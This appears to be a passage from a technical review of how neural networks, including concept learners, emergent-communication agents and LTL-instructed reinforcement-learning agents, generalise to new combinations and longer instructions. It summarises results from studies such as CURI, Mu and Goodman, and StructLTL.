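The pretrained ResNet scored 0.99 on mixed rows with one more square than in training, but 0.09 on pairs of a familiar length with one new part. In Hadley's terms, the second test requires strong systematicity, because pentominoes never occurred in pairs during training.

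This test also required the networks to infer that two shapes with the same label are interchangeable inside a pair, which nothing in training showed. The rule "an image with a pentomino contains a single object" fitted all the training data, and ResNet often labelled the new pairs as single objects. Training on single objects first and adding pairs later raised ResNet's average to 0.31 with one replacement, but the researchers report that the other networks became worse. The comparison shows that longer inputs are not always harder than substitutions, but not that substitutions are harder in general.

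ConceptWorld came closest to testing depth when it changed the scale of its patterns. The networks learned to recognise solid, striped and checkerboard squares of two by two pixels. The researchers then replaced each pixel with a two-by-two square, which adds a level to the definition because the result is a square made of squares. The MLP was almost perfect on the solid colours but scored about 0.5 on stripes and checkerboards. No network scored above 0.67 on either pattern.

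### Inferring a rule from a few scenes

ConceptWorld's networks could learn each class from hundreds of examples. *CURI* (Compositional Reasoning Under Uncertainty; Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2021) instead gave a network a different concept in every problem. The network received 25 labelled scenes, normally five that fitted the concept and 20 that did not, and had to decide which of 25 more scenes fitted it. It was trained on 500,000 of these problems, a form of meta-learning.

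The hypothesis space is the set of concepts that could be the answer. CURI's grammar combines AND, OR and NOT with conditions on colour, shape, size, material and position. It also has comparisons, counts and the quantifiers "every object" and "some object". One possible concept is "there is a blue object and all the others are cubes".

Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020) explain how they sampled the concepts in an earlier version, also called *CURI*. They drew two million expressions with at most six levels in the grammar's tree, which leaves room for only one or two levels of AND and OR above a condition such as "the colour of x is red". From 990,000 images, they discarded concepts that were true of more than 10% or fewer than ten, along with some trivial concepts. This left 14,929 concepts, which they divided between training and test in several ways.

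The Boolean split tests new pairings of operators and colours. It holds back green with AND, green with OR, red with OR, purple with AND, and cyan with AND. Any concept that contains both members of a pair goes into the test set, even if the operator does not apply directly to that colour.

The complexity split tests generalisation to longer concepts. Training concepts have up to 10 symbols, and test concepts have more. The count includes operators and property names, so "the colour of x is red" takes four symbols (x, colour, red and an equals sign). Two such conditions joined by AND take nine, and the quantifier takes at least one more, so the cutoff is only about two attribute mentions.

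A long concept poses the same problem as a short one with the same meaning if the learner sees only scenes. Most of the sampled concepts had a unique meaning, but some meanings could be expressed in up to 80 ways. Vedantam and colleagues describe keeping such synonyms together, either all in training or all in test, only for their random split. Some concepts in the complexity test may therefore have been longer versions of training concepts.

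### How ambiguous the examples are

Several concepts may fit all 25 labelled scenes. Vedantam and colleagues measured this ambiguity using an ideal learner that considers every concept in the hypothesis space. For a new scene, it adds up the probabilities of the concepts that are true of that scene:

P(yes) = Σ P(concept | labelled scenes)

Before it sees any scenes, the ideal learner gives a concept with l symbols a weight proportional to e^(−0.2l). This weighting reflects evidence that people find longer Boolean concepts harder to learn. Suppose only two concepts fit the labelled scenes and one is five symbols longer. The shorter one then has a 73% probability. If a new scene fits only the shorter concept, the ideal learner's probability of "yes" is also 73%.

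The entropy of this prediction measures how uncertain it is:

entropy = −0.73 ln 0.73 − 0.27 ln 0.27 ≈ 0.58

An entropy of 0 means certainty, and the maximum of 0.69 means a 50% prediction. The average entropy was similar for all the splits, so greater ambiguity is unlikely to explain why a network does worse on longer concepts. The ideal learner could still be wrong when its entropy is low, because it could assign high probability to a short but incorrect concept, so it is also useful to compare a network's score with the ideal learner's.

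Vedantam and colleagues compared two ideal learners, one that considers both training and test concepts and one that considers only training concepts. The difference between their scores, the compositionality gap, measures how much a learner can gain on a test by considering concepts beyond those in training. The gap was 34 percentage points for new combinations of properties and counts, and 87 for colours that were in no training concept.

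The gap depends partly on the choice of negative examples, the scenes that do not fit the concept. In the main experiments, the researchers chose negative examples that fitted a rival concept also true of the five positive examples. This rules out rivals that random scenes might not rule out. With random negative examples, the gap was 5.5 points smaller on average.

The next table gives mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks the scenes that fit a concept above the others. Each network ranked 44,787 scenes per problem. Some networks received images, and others received symbolic lists of the objects and their properties. A relation network compares objects in pairs.

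| Input and network | Familiar concepts | New concepts, random split | Boolean split | Complexity split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic lists, relation network | 63.9% | 60.7% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Symbolic lists, transformer | 59.8% | 59.8% | 46.9% | 49.7% |
| Images, relation network | 58.6% | 58.5% | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| Images, transformer | 61.5% | 60.8% | 44.0% | 45.6% |

The best network received perfect descriptions of the objects, but still scored about 8 points lower on longer concepts than on the random split. The image-based transformer scored 15 points lower, so vision probably adds to the difficulty. All four networks scored even lower on new pairings of colours and operators.

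The drop is much smaller when measured by accuracy, averaged over scenes that fit the concept and scenes that do not. The best network scored 87.3% on the random split and 86.5% on longer concepts. A network can classify 25 scenes fairly well with an approximate rule, but the rule's mistakes become clear when the network has to rank tens of thousands.

With symbolic lists, the relation network generally scored better than the ideal learner that knew only the training concepts, so it was doing more than matching new problems to old ones. It still scored well below the ideal learner that knew all the concepts. It also fell short of ideal performance on familiar concepts, so novelty does not explain all of its error.

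The cutoff may not account for all of the 8-point drop, because the random and complexity splits have different test concepts, and long concepts might be harder even for a network that had trained on them. Training networks to write out the concept as well as classify the scenes helped by only 2.8 points on average.

### Describing a set of shapes to another network

CURI's networks can classify scenes without expressing the concept in a form that another system could use. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) made such a description necessary by training two networks together, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives ten target images and ten distractors and sends the student a string of symbols. The student has to use this message to pick out the targets among its own images. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and training reinforces any use of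 them that helps the student.

There are three versions of the game:

| Game | Targets | Student's images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | copies of one object | the same as the teacher's |
| Set reference | different objects that fit a concept | the same as the teacher's |
| Concept | different objects that fit a concept | different from the teacher's |

When the concept is "red triangle", the reference game shows the same red triangle ten times. A message about its exact shade or position would identify it without expressing the concept. Such a message would not help in the concept game, because the student sees different red triangles.

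Each object has one of six colours and one of five shapes. The set-reference and concept games use 312 concepts, which consist of either a single attribute or two attributes joined by AND or OR, with or without NOT before each attribute. The reference game can use only the 30 combinations of a colour and a shape, because one object cannot show whether the message means "blue" or "blue circle". Mu and Goodman held back 20% of the concepts in each set for testing.

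Mu and Goodman also chose examples that test both parts of a concept. For an OR, a third of the targets satisfy only the left part, a third only the right, and a third both. For an AND, a third of the distractors fail only the left part, a third only the right, and a third both. Otherwise, a game about "gray and not circle" might contain no gray circles, and "gray" would be enough to tell the targets from the distractors.

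On unseen concepts, the student was right 98% of the time in the reference game, 87% in the set-reference game and 75% in the concept game. On familiar concepts, its accuracy was 97%, 92% and 88%. Chance was 50%. In a second set of games with photographs of birds, accuracy on unseen species was 89%, 78% and 73%.

The 98% accuracy is the weakest evidence of understanding among these results. When Mu and Goodman moved the networks from the reference game to the concept game, using the same 30 combinations, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks' messages evidently depended on details of the particular images. Networks from the set-reference game still reached 90% in the concept game, even though they had trained only with shared images.

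In early experiments with these two games, the networks often used only colour and ignored shape, which was enough for about 83% accuracy. This shortcut also makes the 87% and 75% harder to interpret. Adding some randomness to the teacher's choice of symbols during training helped the networks move beyond relying on colour alone.

When Mu and Goodman then replaced the teacher's message with the true formula, the student's accuracy rose to 99.8% on both familiar and unseen concepts. A student network of this design can therefore interpret new two-attribute formulas. The lower accuracy in the games comes from earlier steps, in which the teacher has to infer the concept from images and the two networks have to agree on how to express it.

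### Measuring structure in a learned language

Accuracy alone does not show whether the language has reusable parts. Mu and Goodman first used two measures that treat each message as indivisible. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the message is once the concept is known, and is 0 if the teacher always uses the same message for a given concept. Adjusted mutual information measures how well messages and concepts predict each other, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

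| Game | Conditional entropy | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Set reference | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Concept | 2.4 | 0.66 |

In the concept game, for example, most messages for "red and triangle" were the same string, "deeee" (the letters are arbitrary names for the symbols). The reference game produced many different messages for red triangles. But a language with 312 unrelated names would score perfectly on both measures, so a high score shows that a language is consistent, but not that it is compositional.

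Topographic similarity compares the messages themselves. It is the correlation between the number of changes needed to turn one concept's formula into another's and the number needed to turn one concept's message into the other's. "Red AND triangle" and "red AND circle" differ by one change, so their messages should also be similar. The set-reference and concept games had higher topographic similarity than the reference game throughout training. It also increased with the number of targets, probably because a larger set makes it harder to rely on details of individual images.

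### A test for AND, OR and NOT

A high correlation does not identify what the parts of a message do. Mu and Goodman therefore tested whether the language had regular ways of expressing the logical operators. In the case of AND, the test works as follows:

1. For every single attribute, a small language model learns to imitate the teacher's messages, such as those for "red" and for "triangle".
2. Another network learns to combine two such messages into the teacher's message for the joint concept, such as "red AND triangle".
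3. The combining network receives messages for a pair of attributes that it has not seen joined.
4. The student receives the resulting message and tries to pick out the targets.

If the student succeeds, the combining network has found something that works like the word "and" in English. It need not be a separate symbol, since the network may transform the two messages in any way. OR has its own combining network. The table gives the student's accuracy on AND and OR concepts that the combining networks had not seen:

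| Message sent to the student | Set-reference game | Concept game |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own message | 86% | 84% |
| Output of the combining network | 65% | 70% |
| The teacher's message for the most similar other concept | 56% | 56% |
| A random message from the teacher | 50% | 50% |

The learned operators worked better than reusing a message from a similar concept, so the languages had some regular structure. But the operators worked much worse than the teacher's own messages. In one example, the message for "yellow AND triangle" contained symbols from the messages for both attributes, while the message for "green AND triangle" contained symbols from "green" but none from "triangle". The gap could be due to irregularities in the language or to the combining network failing to learn a regular rule.

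The test could not show whether the languages had a general NOT. The NOT network had too few negated attributes to learn from, and it memorised its examples even when Mu and Goodman replaced the messages with perfectly regular formulas.

### Generalising without a compositional language

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that the most structured languages were not the best at expressing new concepts. They used a simpler game without images. A sender received an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and sent a fixed-length message from which a receiver had to reconstruct every attribute. They tested the agents on the 10% of combinations that were absent from training.

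The researchers measured topographic similarity and two more specific properties. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message concerns only one attribute, as in "red triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. The score for one position is

(information about its main attribute − information about the next one) / entropy of its symbols

and the language's score is the average over positions. The other measure applies the same idea to how often each symbol occurs, and ignores order.

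With enough possible objects, the networks handled new combinations almost perfectly. Accuracy rose with the variety of objects even when the number of training examples stayed the same. Accuracy had almost no relation to the structure of the language. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a correlation in 141 settings and found a significant one on any of the three measures in only four. In one setting, languages with more than 98% accuracy had positional disentanglement scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.72, where 1 is the maximum.

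One of these languages shows how a partly irregular code can work. Its objects had two attributes and its messages had three symbols. The third symbol mostly gave the first attribute and the second symbol mostly gave the second attribute, but some symbols were ambiguous. The first symbol helped resolve the ambiguities for both attributes. When the researchers shuffled the first symbol between messages, the receiver got both attributes right only 61% of the time, compared with over 99% for the original messages.

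Structure still had benefits. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% achieved more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. Only 11% of those with topographic similarity above 0.5 did so, which makes topographic similarity a poor guide to generalisation. A newly trained receiver also learned more structured languages more easily and was better at interpreting unseen combinations in them.

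These findings change how to read Mu and Goodman's results, in which the concept game's more regular language did not give it higher accuracy on unseen concepts, and the reference game had the least regular language and the highest accuracy. The games differ in difficulty, so this does not show that structure is useless. The effect of variety also suggests that 312 concepts about two properties may be too few for these networks to generalise as well as they can.

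### What a test of longer concepts would require

Both sets of games test generalisation to new combinations, but neither tests extrapolation. Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of attributes and the message length fixed within each game. Mu and Goodman used at most two attribute mentions in both training and testing, and limited messages to five symbols, the length of their longest formulas, such as "NOT red AND NOT circle". In an additional experiment, they allowed 20 symbols but used the same concepts.

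Mu and Goodman propose "green OR (blue AND triangle)" as an example for a future test. This concept would fit within the five-symbol limit if each operator came before the terms it joins, as in "OR green AND blue triangle". Fourteen symbols also allow 537,824 different five-symbol messages, enough to give every concept an arbitrary name. But a formula with four attributes and three operators needs seven symbols, so a test of increasing length would need a higher limit. Training would also have to include messages of varied lengths. Otherwise the teacher might learn to stop too early, or the student might fail because of the unusual length of the message rather than that of the concept.

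The objects also need more properties. If they have only a colour and a shape, "red AND triangle" already specifies both, and another positive attribute would be redundant or contradictory. Adding size and texture would allow longer conjunctions with new meanings.

The images have to distinguish the concept from simpler ones. For "green OR (blue AND triangle)", the distractors should include blue circles to rule out "green OR blue", and red triangles to rule out "green OR triangle". As concepts grow, 20 images may no longer be enough to rule out every simpler concept. Researchers could check this with an ideal learner like the one in CURI.

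A failure could still come from the teacher, the student or the language between them. Giving the student the true formula would separately test whether it can interpret longer concepts. To test the language, one could apply the learned operators twice, first combining the messages for "blue" and "triangle" with AND, then joining the result to the message for "green" with OR. Mu and Goodman trained these operators only on single attributes and their negations, so success would be evidence of a recursive rule. Failure would be harder to interpret because the teacher's own messages might work even if no simple rule connects them to their parts, as Chaabouni and colleagues found with new combinations.

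## Agents that follow instructions beyond their training length

An agent in a simulated room responds to an instruction such as "find something that is not a box" with a series of movements. Most such agents learn a policy by reinforcement learning, from rewards for their actions. The policy is a network that chooses each action from the current view and the instruction. A failure is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a true-or-false question, because an agent can understand the instruction and still run out of time before reaching the right object.

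### Negating an object for the first time

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues placed an agent in a 3D room with two objects. The agent learned to find every object in a set by name, but it learned "find a not x" for only some of them. The researchers then gave it the negated instruction with the other names, which tests strong systematicity in Hadley's sense.

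| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent that guessed between the two objects would score 50%. This agent scored 40%, so it went to the object it should have avoided more often than to the other one. Clumsy navigation or random choice would not produce this preference, so the agent must have learned a rule that favours the wrong object. An agent that always ignored "not" would score 0% on the new names, and one that ignored it a fifth of the time and otherwise guessed would score 40%.

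The rule "go to the named object, except after these six phrases" fitted all of the agent's training, because every name other than the six negated ones had occurred only in instructions that rewarded the agent for going to the named object. Hill and colleagues suspected a related rule, in which "not x" stands for the memorised set of other objects that the agent has learned to negate. Memorising exceptions is easy for six objects and harder for 100, which may be why the larger set led to something closer to a general "not".

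The same kind of agent had much less trouble with verbs than with negation. After learning to find all the objects and lift some of them, it lifted the rest almost perfectly. Both "find a pencil" and "lift a pencil" require the agent to go to the pencil, whereas "not a pencil" requires it to go to a different object.

The surroundings also affected generalisation. When the task was to put objects on a bed, the agent succeeded with 63% of new objects in the 3D room but only 40% in a grid world seen from above. When the grid-world view moved with the agent, the figure rose to 60%, although the logic of the task had not changed.

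### Negation from six instructions

A hundred examples per operator would be a heavy requirement for most applications. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) argued that six can be enough if the visual part of the network suits the environment. Their main environment was a Minecraft-inspired grid of tiles, each nine pixels wide. If the patches that a CNN scans line up with the tiles and the output has one cell per tile, each cell describes one object. Otherwise a cell may mix parts of neighbouring objects.

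The researchers designed their test to expose agents that navigate well but ignore instructions. Each map contains one object that gives a reward and one that gives a penalty. A reliable instruction points to the first and a deceptive instruction points to the second. Training used only reliable instructions, so an agent that follows instructions should collect much less when they are deceptive. The table shows rewards for negated instructions about unseen objects, where 1 is the score of an agent that moves at random:

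| Visual network | Reliable, 6 training objects | Deceptive, 6 | Reliable, 20 | Deceptive, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-CNN (not aligned with the tiles) | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| ResNet (partly aligned) | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Env-CNN (fully aligned) | 2.20 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.14 |

After training on six objects, the Atari-CNN agent collected the most reward of the three agents, but it collected the same reward whatever the instruction was, so it had learned to reach objects quickly and nothing about "not". The Env-CNN agent collected less reward but followed instructions. It also passed the test for "or", with 2.23 against 0.57.

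In this grid the instruction contained a picture of the object, so the agent could match images without knowing any names. The pictures were not essential to the result, since the fully aligned network again generalised "not" from six objects in a second environment with written instructions (2.01 against 0.41).

León and colleagues showed that a hundred examples are not always necessary, but their agents had two advantages. The network's design used the size of the tiles, which has no equivalent in a camera image of a real room. They also kept the version of each network that did best on a separate set of unseen objects, and they attribute part of the difference from Hill's results to this selection. Results varied widely across the five runs of each network, so six examples will not always be enough.

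The same agents also carried out instructions longer than any in training, such as this one:

((wood; grass) ∪ (iron; axe)); workbench; (toolshed~)

The semicolon means "then", ∪ means "or" and ~ means "something other than". The agent must collect either wood and then grass, or iron and then an axe. After that it must go to the workbench and finally to anything except the toolshed. A hand-written program lists the two valid sequences and first sends the network the task "wood or iron". If the agent gets wood, the program drops the iron sequence and sends "grass".

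On 200 maps with long instructions about unseen objects, the fully aligned network trained on 20 objects scored 7.45, while the unaligned one scored 2.99. Because the networks received only one short task at a time, these scores measure how well they handle new objects several times in a row, not how well they generalise to longer instructions. The recursive models of Yang and colleagues also isolate subproblems, but they have to write the calls themselves.

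### From two attributes to three

*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (Lin, Azaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose network itself received the longer instruction. The agent stood in a room with four possible targets and learned to walk to the one named in an instruction such as "red sphere" or "blue cube". It trained on 20 of the 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes, and eventually handled the other five as well. Later targets each consisted of two objects of the same colour, with instructions such as "red sphere cylinder".

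Reaching the target earned 10 points. The agent lost 3 for touching a wrong object, 1 for touching a wall and 10 for running out of time. These are the average scores on three-part instructions, without any training on them:

| Training | Related to training pairs | Unrelated to training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −29.2 | −36.5 |
| Colour and shape together, 67,400 episodes | 2.8 | −5.1 |
| Colour and shape together, 168,600 episodes | −8.3 | −23.2 |
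| Colour or shape alone, 168,000 episodes | 1.2 | −4.0 |
| Colour or shape alone, then 600 episodes of both together | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The last agent was trained on instructions of two different lengths, and it was the only one that could follow instructions of a third length. More training at length two made the agent worse at length three, perhaps because it became too specialised in single objects. This suggests that training on a range of lengths below the cutoff matters more than training on many examples at the cutoff, although the study trained only three agents per condition.

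The scores don't show how well the best agent understood the longer instructions. An agent that always reached the target would average 5.5 if it touched three wrong objects in every two episodes, or if it bumped into walls nine times in every two episodes. The form of the input also made the step to three parts smaller than it looks, because the network did not have to read a longer string or interpret word order. It had one switch for each colour and one for each shape, so "red sphere cylinder" turned on two shape switches instead of one.

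A later study, *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025), used instructions with a determiner, a colour and a shape, such as "few yellow cubes". "Few" meant two or three objects and "many" meant seven to nine, while "these" and "those" depended on the objects' distance from a human figure in the room. Agents trained on 160 of the 200 combinations until they succeeded 80% of the time, and then succeeded 76% to 79% of the time on the remaining 40, where chance was 25%. This is strong evidence of generalisation to new combinations, but every test instruction had the same three-part structure as those in training.

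An agent that had already learned prepositions also trained on instructions with seven parts, such as "a red cube above many black cubes", and reached 53% success after a further 100,000 episodes. The training set had 120,000 of these instructions, so the agent saw most of them no more than once. It adapted quickly, but because it had now trained on seven-part instructions, this result doesn't show that it could follow instructions beyond its training length.

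### Longer commands and longer programs

The best-known length test for agents is part of gSCAN, which Ruis and colleagues introduced in 2020. gSCAN puts commands like those of SCAN into a grid world. In its length split, networks train on sequences of up to 15 actions and are tested on longer ones. Ruis and colleagues' network got about 2% of the longer sequences exactly right. But the commands do not become longer. "Walk to the red circle while spinning" takes more actions when the circle is further away, so a network could understand the command completely and still fail the test.

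*Reinforcement Learning of Implicit and Explicit Control Flow in Instructions* (Brooks, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) lengthened the instruction itself. Its agents followed small programs with "if", "else" and "while" lines, for example to mine iron as long as the map contained more iron than gold. Training programs had 1 to 10 lines and test programs had 11 to 50. The agent only chose commands such as "mine iron", and a separate, previously trained network did the walking, which made the programs much easier to carry out.

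The agent keeps a pointer to its current line. If the condition of an "if" line is false, the pointer has to jump past the lines that depend on it. A network that learns how far to jump has no practice with jumps of 30 lines. Brooks and colleagues instead made the network learn where to stop. It scans outwards from the current line and gives each line a stopping probability s, based on that line and its context. The probability of landing on line i is

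P(i) = sᵢ × Π (1 − sₖ)

where the product covers every line k that the scan passes before it reaches i. Suppose the right line has s = 0.98 and all the others have s = 0.01. The pointer then lands correctly 95% of the time if the scan passes three other lines first, and 72% of the time if it passes 30. Longer jumps are less reliable, but the same learned rule covers all of them.

The three comparison networks without this design failed entirely on the longer programs. The full design did best, and its performance fell only moderately as programs grew from 10–20 lines to 40–50. A version that kept the context-reading part but predicted jump distances came second, so the scan accounts for only part of the success.

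A 50-line program need not be deeply nested, since it can consist of many short blocks in a row. A second experiment came closer to varying depth. It used a game inspired by StarCraft, in which some buildings can only be built after others, and the instructions list these requirements. The researchers trained agents on chains of requirements up to three levels deep and tested them on chains up to 16 levels deep. The scanning agent again did best. However, Brooks and colleagues designed the scan for this kind of jump, so the result is better evidence of what a suitable design can do than of what an ordinary network learns.

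### Adding time to a Boolean concept

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both the conditions in a task and their order. It takes AND, OR and NOT and adds operators for time. F means "eventually", G means "always" and U means "until". Consider a robot among coloured zones with this task:

NOT (purple OR yellow) U (red AND F green)

The robot must stay out of purple and yellow zones until it enters a red one. From then on, it must eventually reach a green zone, and it may cross purple and yellow ones. The parts without F or U are ordinary Boolean concepts, true or false at each moment. A program can therefore check whether the robot has completed the task, which lets researchers generate thousands of training tasks with correct rewards.

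Existing agents receive such formulas in several forms:

| System | What the policy network receives |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the formula's syntax tree, shortened as the agent makes progress |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of steps, each a list of acceptable situations |
| GenZ-LTL | only the current step |
| StructLTL | a sequence of steps, each a pair of Boolean formulas |

### Feeding in the syntax tree

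LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a network to the formula's syntax tree. After each event, a program rewrites the formula so that it covers only what remains to be done. Once the robot in the example has entered the red zone, the formula becomes "F green". The network still has to learn from rewards what F and U mean.

*Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) builds a new network for each formula. Every operator and every proposition (a basic condition such as "the robot holds the gem") has its own small recurrent network, and the program connects these in the shape of the formula's tree. All uses of "until" share the same parameters. The researchers trained on formulas with 1 to 10 operators and propositions in total, and tested on formulas with up to 20.

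They used two environments. In Craft, a robot moves around a map and picks up resources. In Symbol there is no map, and the agent writes a sequence of 15 symbols that satisfies the formula. The table compares the tree-shaped network with an ordinary one that reads the formula as a string, and with one that does not receive the formula at all:

| New test formulas | Symbol: tree | Symbol: string | Symbol: no formula | Craft: tree | Craft: string | Craft: no formula |
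|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 elements | 90% | 74% | 15% | 67% | 59% | 48% |
| 10–15 elements | 60% | 39% | 10% | 52% | 36% | 38% |
| 15–20 elements | 39% | 23% | 12% | 57% | 31% | 31% |

In Craft, the string-reading network did no better on longer formulas than the network that never saw them. Without the comparison in the last column, its 31% success rate could be mistaken for partial understanding. The tree-shaped network did use the longer formulas, and its success rate in Craft hardly fell as formulas got longer.

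Symbol shows the effect of length more clearly because it involves no walking. The tree-shaped network's success rate fell from 90% to 39% when the average depth of the formulas rose from 4.7 to 8.1. The answers always had 15 symbols, so longer formulas did not give the agent more steps in which to make a mistake. If errors at each step were independent, the error rate per step would have risen from 0.7% to about 6%. The network must have interpreted the longer formulas less accurately. Its structure matched them perfectly, but that is evidently not enough if the small networks inside it pass on imprecise messages.

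### Feeding in an automaton

An automaton is a finite-state device, here with one state for each stage of progress. For the coloured zones, it stays in its first state until the agent enters red, then moves to a second state, and reaches a final state when the agent enters green. If the agent enters purple or yellow too early, the automaton moves to a permanent failure state. Standard software can build an automaton from any LTL formula, so the network no longer has to learn the temporal operators.

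The network still needs a description of the condition for each move. DeepLTL, published in 2025, lists every assignment that permits it, where an assignment is the set of propositions that are true at one moment. Suppose there are four propositions, a, b, c and d, and the condition is "a AND NOT c". The list has four entries:

{a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}

Each additional proposition that does not affect the condition doubles the length of the list. With ten propositions in total, the same two-part condition has 256 entries. The list also does not show how conditions are related, such as that "a AND NOT c" combines two simpler ones.

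Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, proposed replacing these lists with short Boolean formulas. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, developed the idea into StructLTL. For each step it gives the policy one formula to satisfy and one to avoid. The coloured-zone task becomes

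1. reach "red", avoid "purple OR yellow"
2. reach "green", with nothing to avoid

An algorithm from circuit design finds the shortest version of each formula that is an OR of ANDs. The network then encodes the formula as follows:

z = f_OR( Σᵢ f_AND( Σⱼ Π(eᵢⱼ) ) )

Here eᵢⱼ is a learned list of 16 numbers for the proposition in position j of group i. Π leaves the list alone if the proposition is positive, and multiplies it by a learned matrix N if it is negated. The network adds up the lists in each AND group and applies the learned function f_AND. It then adds up the results for all groups and applies f_OR. For "(crate AND NOT vase) OR door" this gives

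z = f_OR( f_AND(crate + N·vase) + f_AND(door) )

Addition ignores order, so "crate AND door" and "door AND crate" have the same encoding. The formula can also take any number of terms without new parameters. But it may not generalise correctly, because the sum of three lists may lie outside the range on which f_AND was trained.

### Conjunctions of three and tasks of twelve steps

Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse, where an agent carries crates and vases between two regions and a door. They limited training to conjunctions of at most two propositions and then gave the agents tasks with three. In the simpler tasks, the agent had to be in a given place with both a crate and a vase. In the harder ones, it also had to put both down there before leaving. The figures are average success rates over ten training runs:

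| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry both to region A | 78% | 77% | 97% |
| Carry both to region B | 70% | 75% | 96% |
| Carry both to the door | 70% | 57% | 95% |
| Carry both to region A and put them down | 4% | 59% | 96% |
| Carry both to region B and put them down | 11% | 65% | 89% |
| Carry both to the door and put them down | 12% | 45% | 77% |

One of these tasks, delivering both objects to region B, also occurs in the main experiment, where training included conjunctions of three. There StructLTL succeeded 97% of the time and DeepLTL 58%. The cutoff therefore lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points for StructLTL and about 47 for DeepLTL. DeepLTL often failed the task even without the cutoff, but most of its failures with the cutoff came from the missing training examples.

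DeepLTL's lists help to explain the difference. If the three places do not overlap, "crate AND vase AND region A" describes exactly one assignment. DeepLTL was trained on this assignment only in lists with others, such as the list for "crate AND vase", and never as a goal by itself. StructLTL's encoder, by contrast, receives the same three propositions it was trained on in shorter formulas.

The second test used sequences of up to 12 steps, whereas training sequences had at most two. The tasks were randomly generated and had the form F(a AND F(b AND F(c …))). StructLTL did better than the other systems and kept high success rates, although longer tasks were harder. Even an agent that understood the instructions perfectly would succeed less often on longer tasks, because errors accumulate from step to step.

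### What the program does and what the network learns

When a task has 12 nested levels, the policy never receives the nested formula. The program turns it into a flat list of 12 steps and removes each one after the agent completes it. Training uses random sequences of Boolean formulas, which do not contain the temporal operators F or U. The ability to handle deep temporal nesting therefore comes almost entirely from the program.

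The network reads the list with an attention mechanism that favours nearby steps. It subtracts m from the score of the next step, 2m from the one after, and so on. In the warehouse, where m is 5, the next step has less than 1% of the current step's weight if their scores are otherwise equal, and later steps have practically none. The network therefore gets much the same input from a long list as from a short one.

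The program also removes nesting within the Boolean formulas. The running example, "(red AND NOT square) OR NOT (blue OR (circle AND large))", has a depth of 4. In the world of 12 kinds of object, the program could replace it with

red OR (green AND square) OR (green AND small)

which has a depth of 2. If this were a condition to reach, the program would even split it at the ORs into three separate plans, and choose the one with the best estimated chance of success. The network would only have to understand "red", "green AND square" or "green AND small".

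This flattening works well with the five propositions of the warehouse, but its cost can grow exponentially. A concept such as

(a₁ OR b₁) AND (a₂ OR b₂) AND … AND (a₁₀ OR b₁₀)

has 20 attribute mentions. Written as an OR of ANDs, it has 1,024 groups of ten. A network that could interpret the nested form directly would avoid this expansion, but StructLTL's encoder has no way to represent it.

The network does learn to interpret and act on a conjunction of three after training on conjunctions of two. The built-in encoder contributes a great deal to this kind of skill. In a separate experiment without a cutoff, Jackermeier and colleagues replaced the encoder with a recurrent network that read each formula symbol by symbol, and then with a general network for syntax trees. Both did worse, especially once training reached the more complex formulas.

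The network also learns to plan ahead. In one environment, all green zones disappear as soon as the agent enters a purple zone. When the task was to visit both colours in any order, StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time and GenZ-LTL 51%. GenZ-LTL receives only one step at a time, so it has no reason to visit green first. An agent that understood "purple" and "green" perfectly but chose the order at random would score about the same.

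### Misunderstanding an instruction or failing to carry it out

GenZ-LTL fails on the disappearing zones for some reason other than misreading a condition or steering poorly. A success rate cannot distinguish these causes of failure, so the experimenter has to change one source of difficulty at a time.

*In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) varied the instruction and the map separately. It trained agents on maps 7 to 10 tiles wide, with tasks such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword", then tested them with both familiar and new instructions on maps 7, 14 and 22 tiles wide. If an agent does well with familiar instructions on the largest map but badly with new instructions on the smallest, its problem is with the instructions. The opposite pattern points to a problem with navigation.

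Their network separates the two abilities into two streams. One stream describes the surroundings without receiving the instruction. A second, narrow stream combines the instruction with the view into a compact description of the current goal. "Go to the red square" and "go to the green square" can then produce the same goal description if the named square is in the same corner. León and colleagues found that this arrangement improved generalisation to new instructions.

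Pairs of equivalent expressions, like those in Hob-VL, could also separate an agent's ability to understand longer instructions from its ability to navigate. On the same map, "find an object that is not (not red or not large)" should send an agent to the same place as "find a large red object". If the agent fails only on the longer version, navigation cannot be the reason. None of these agent studies used such pairs.

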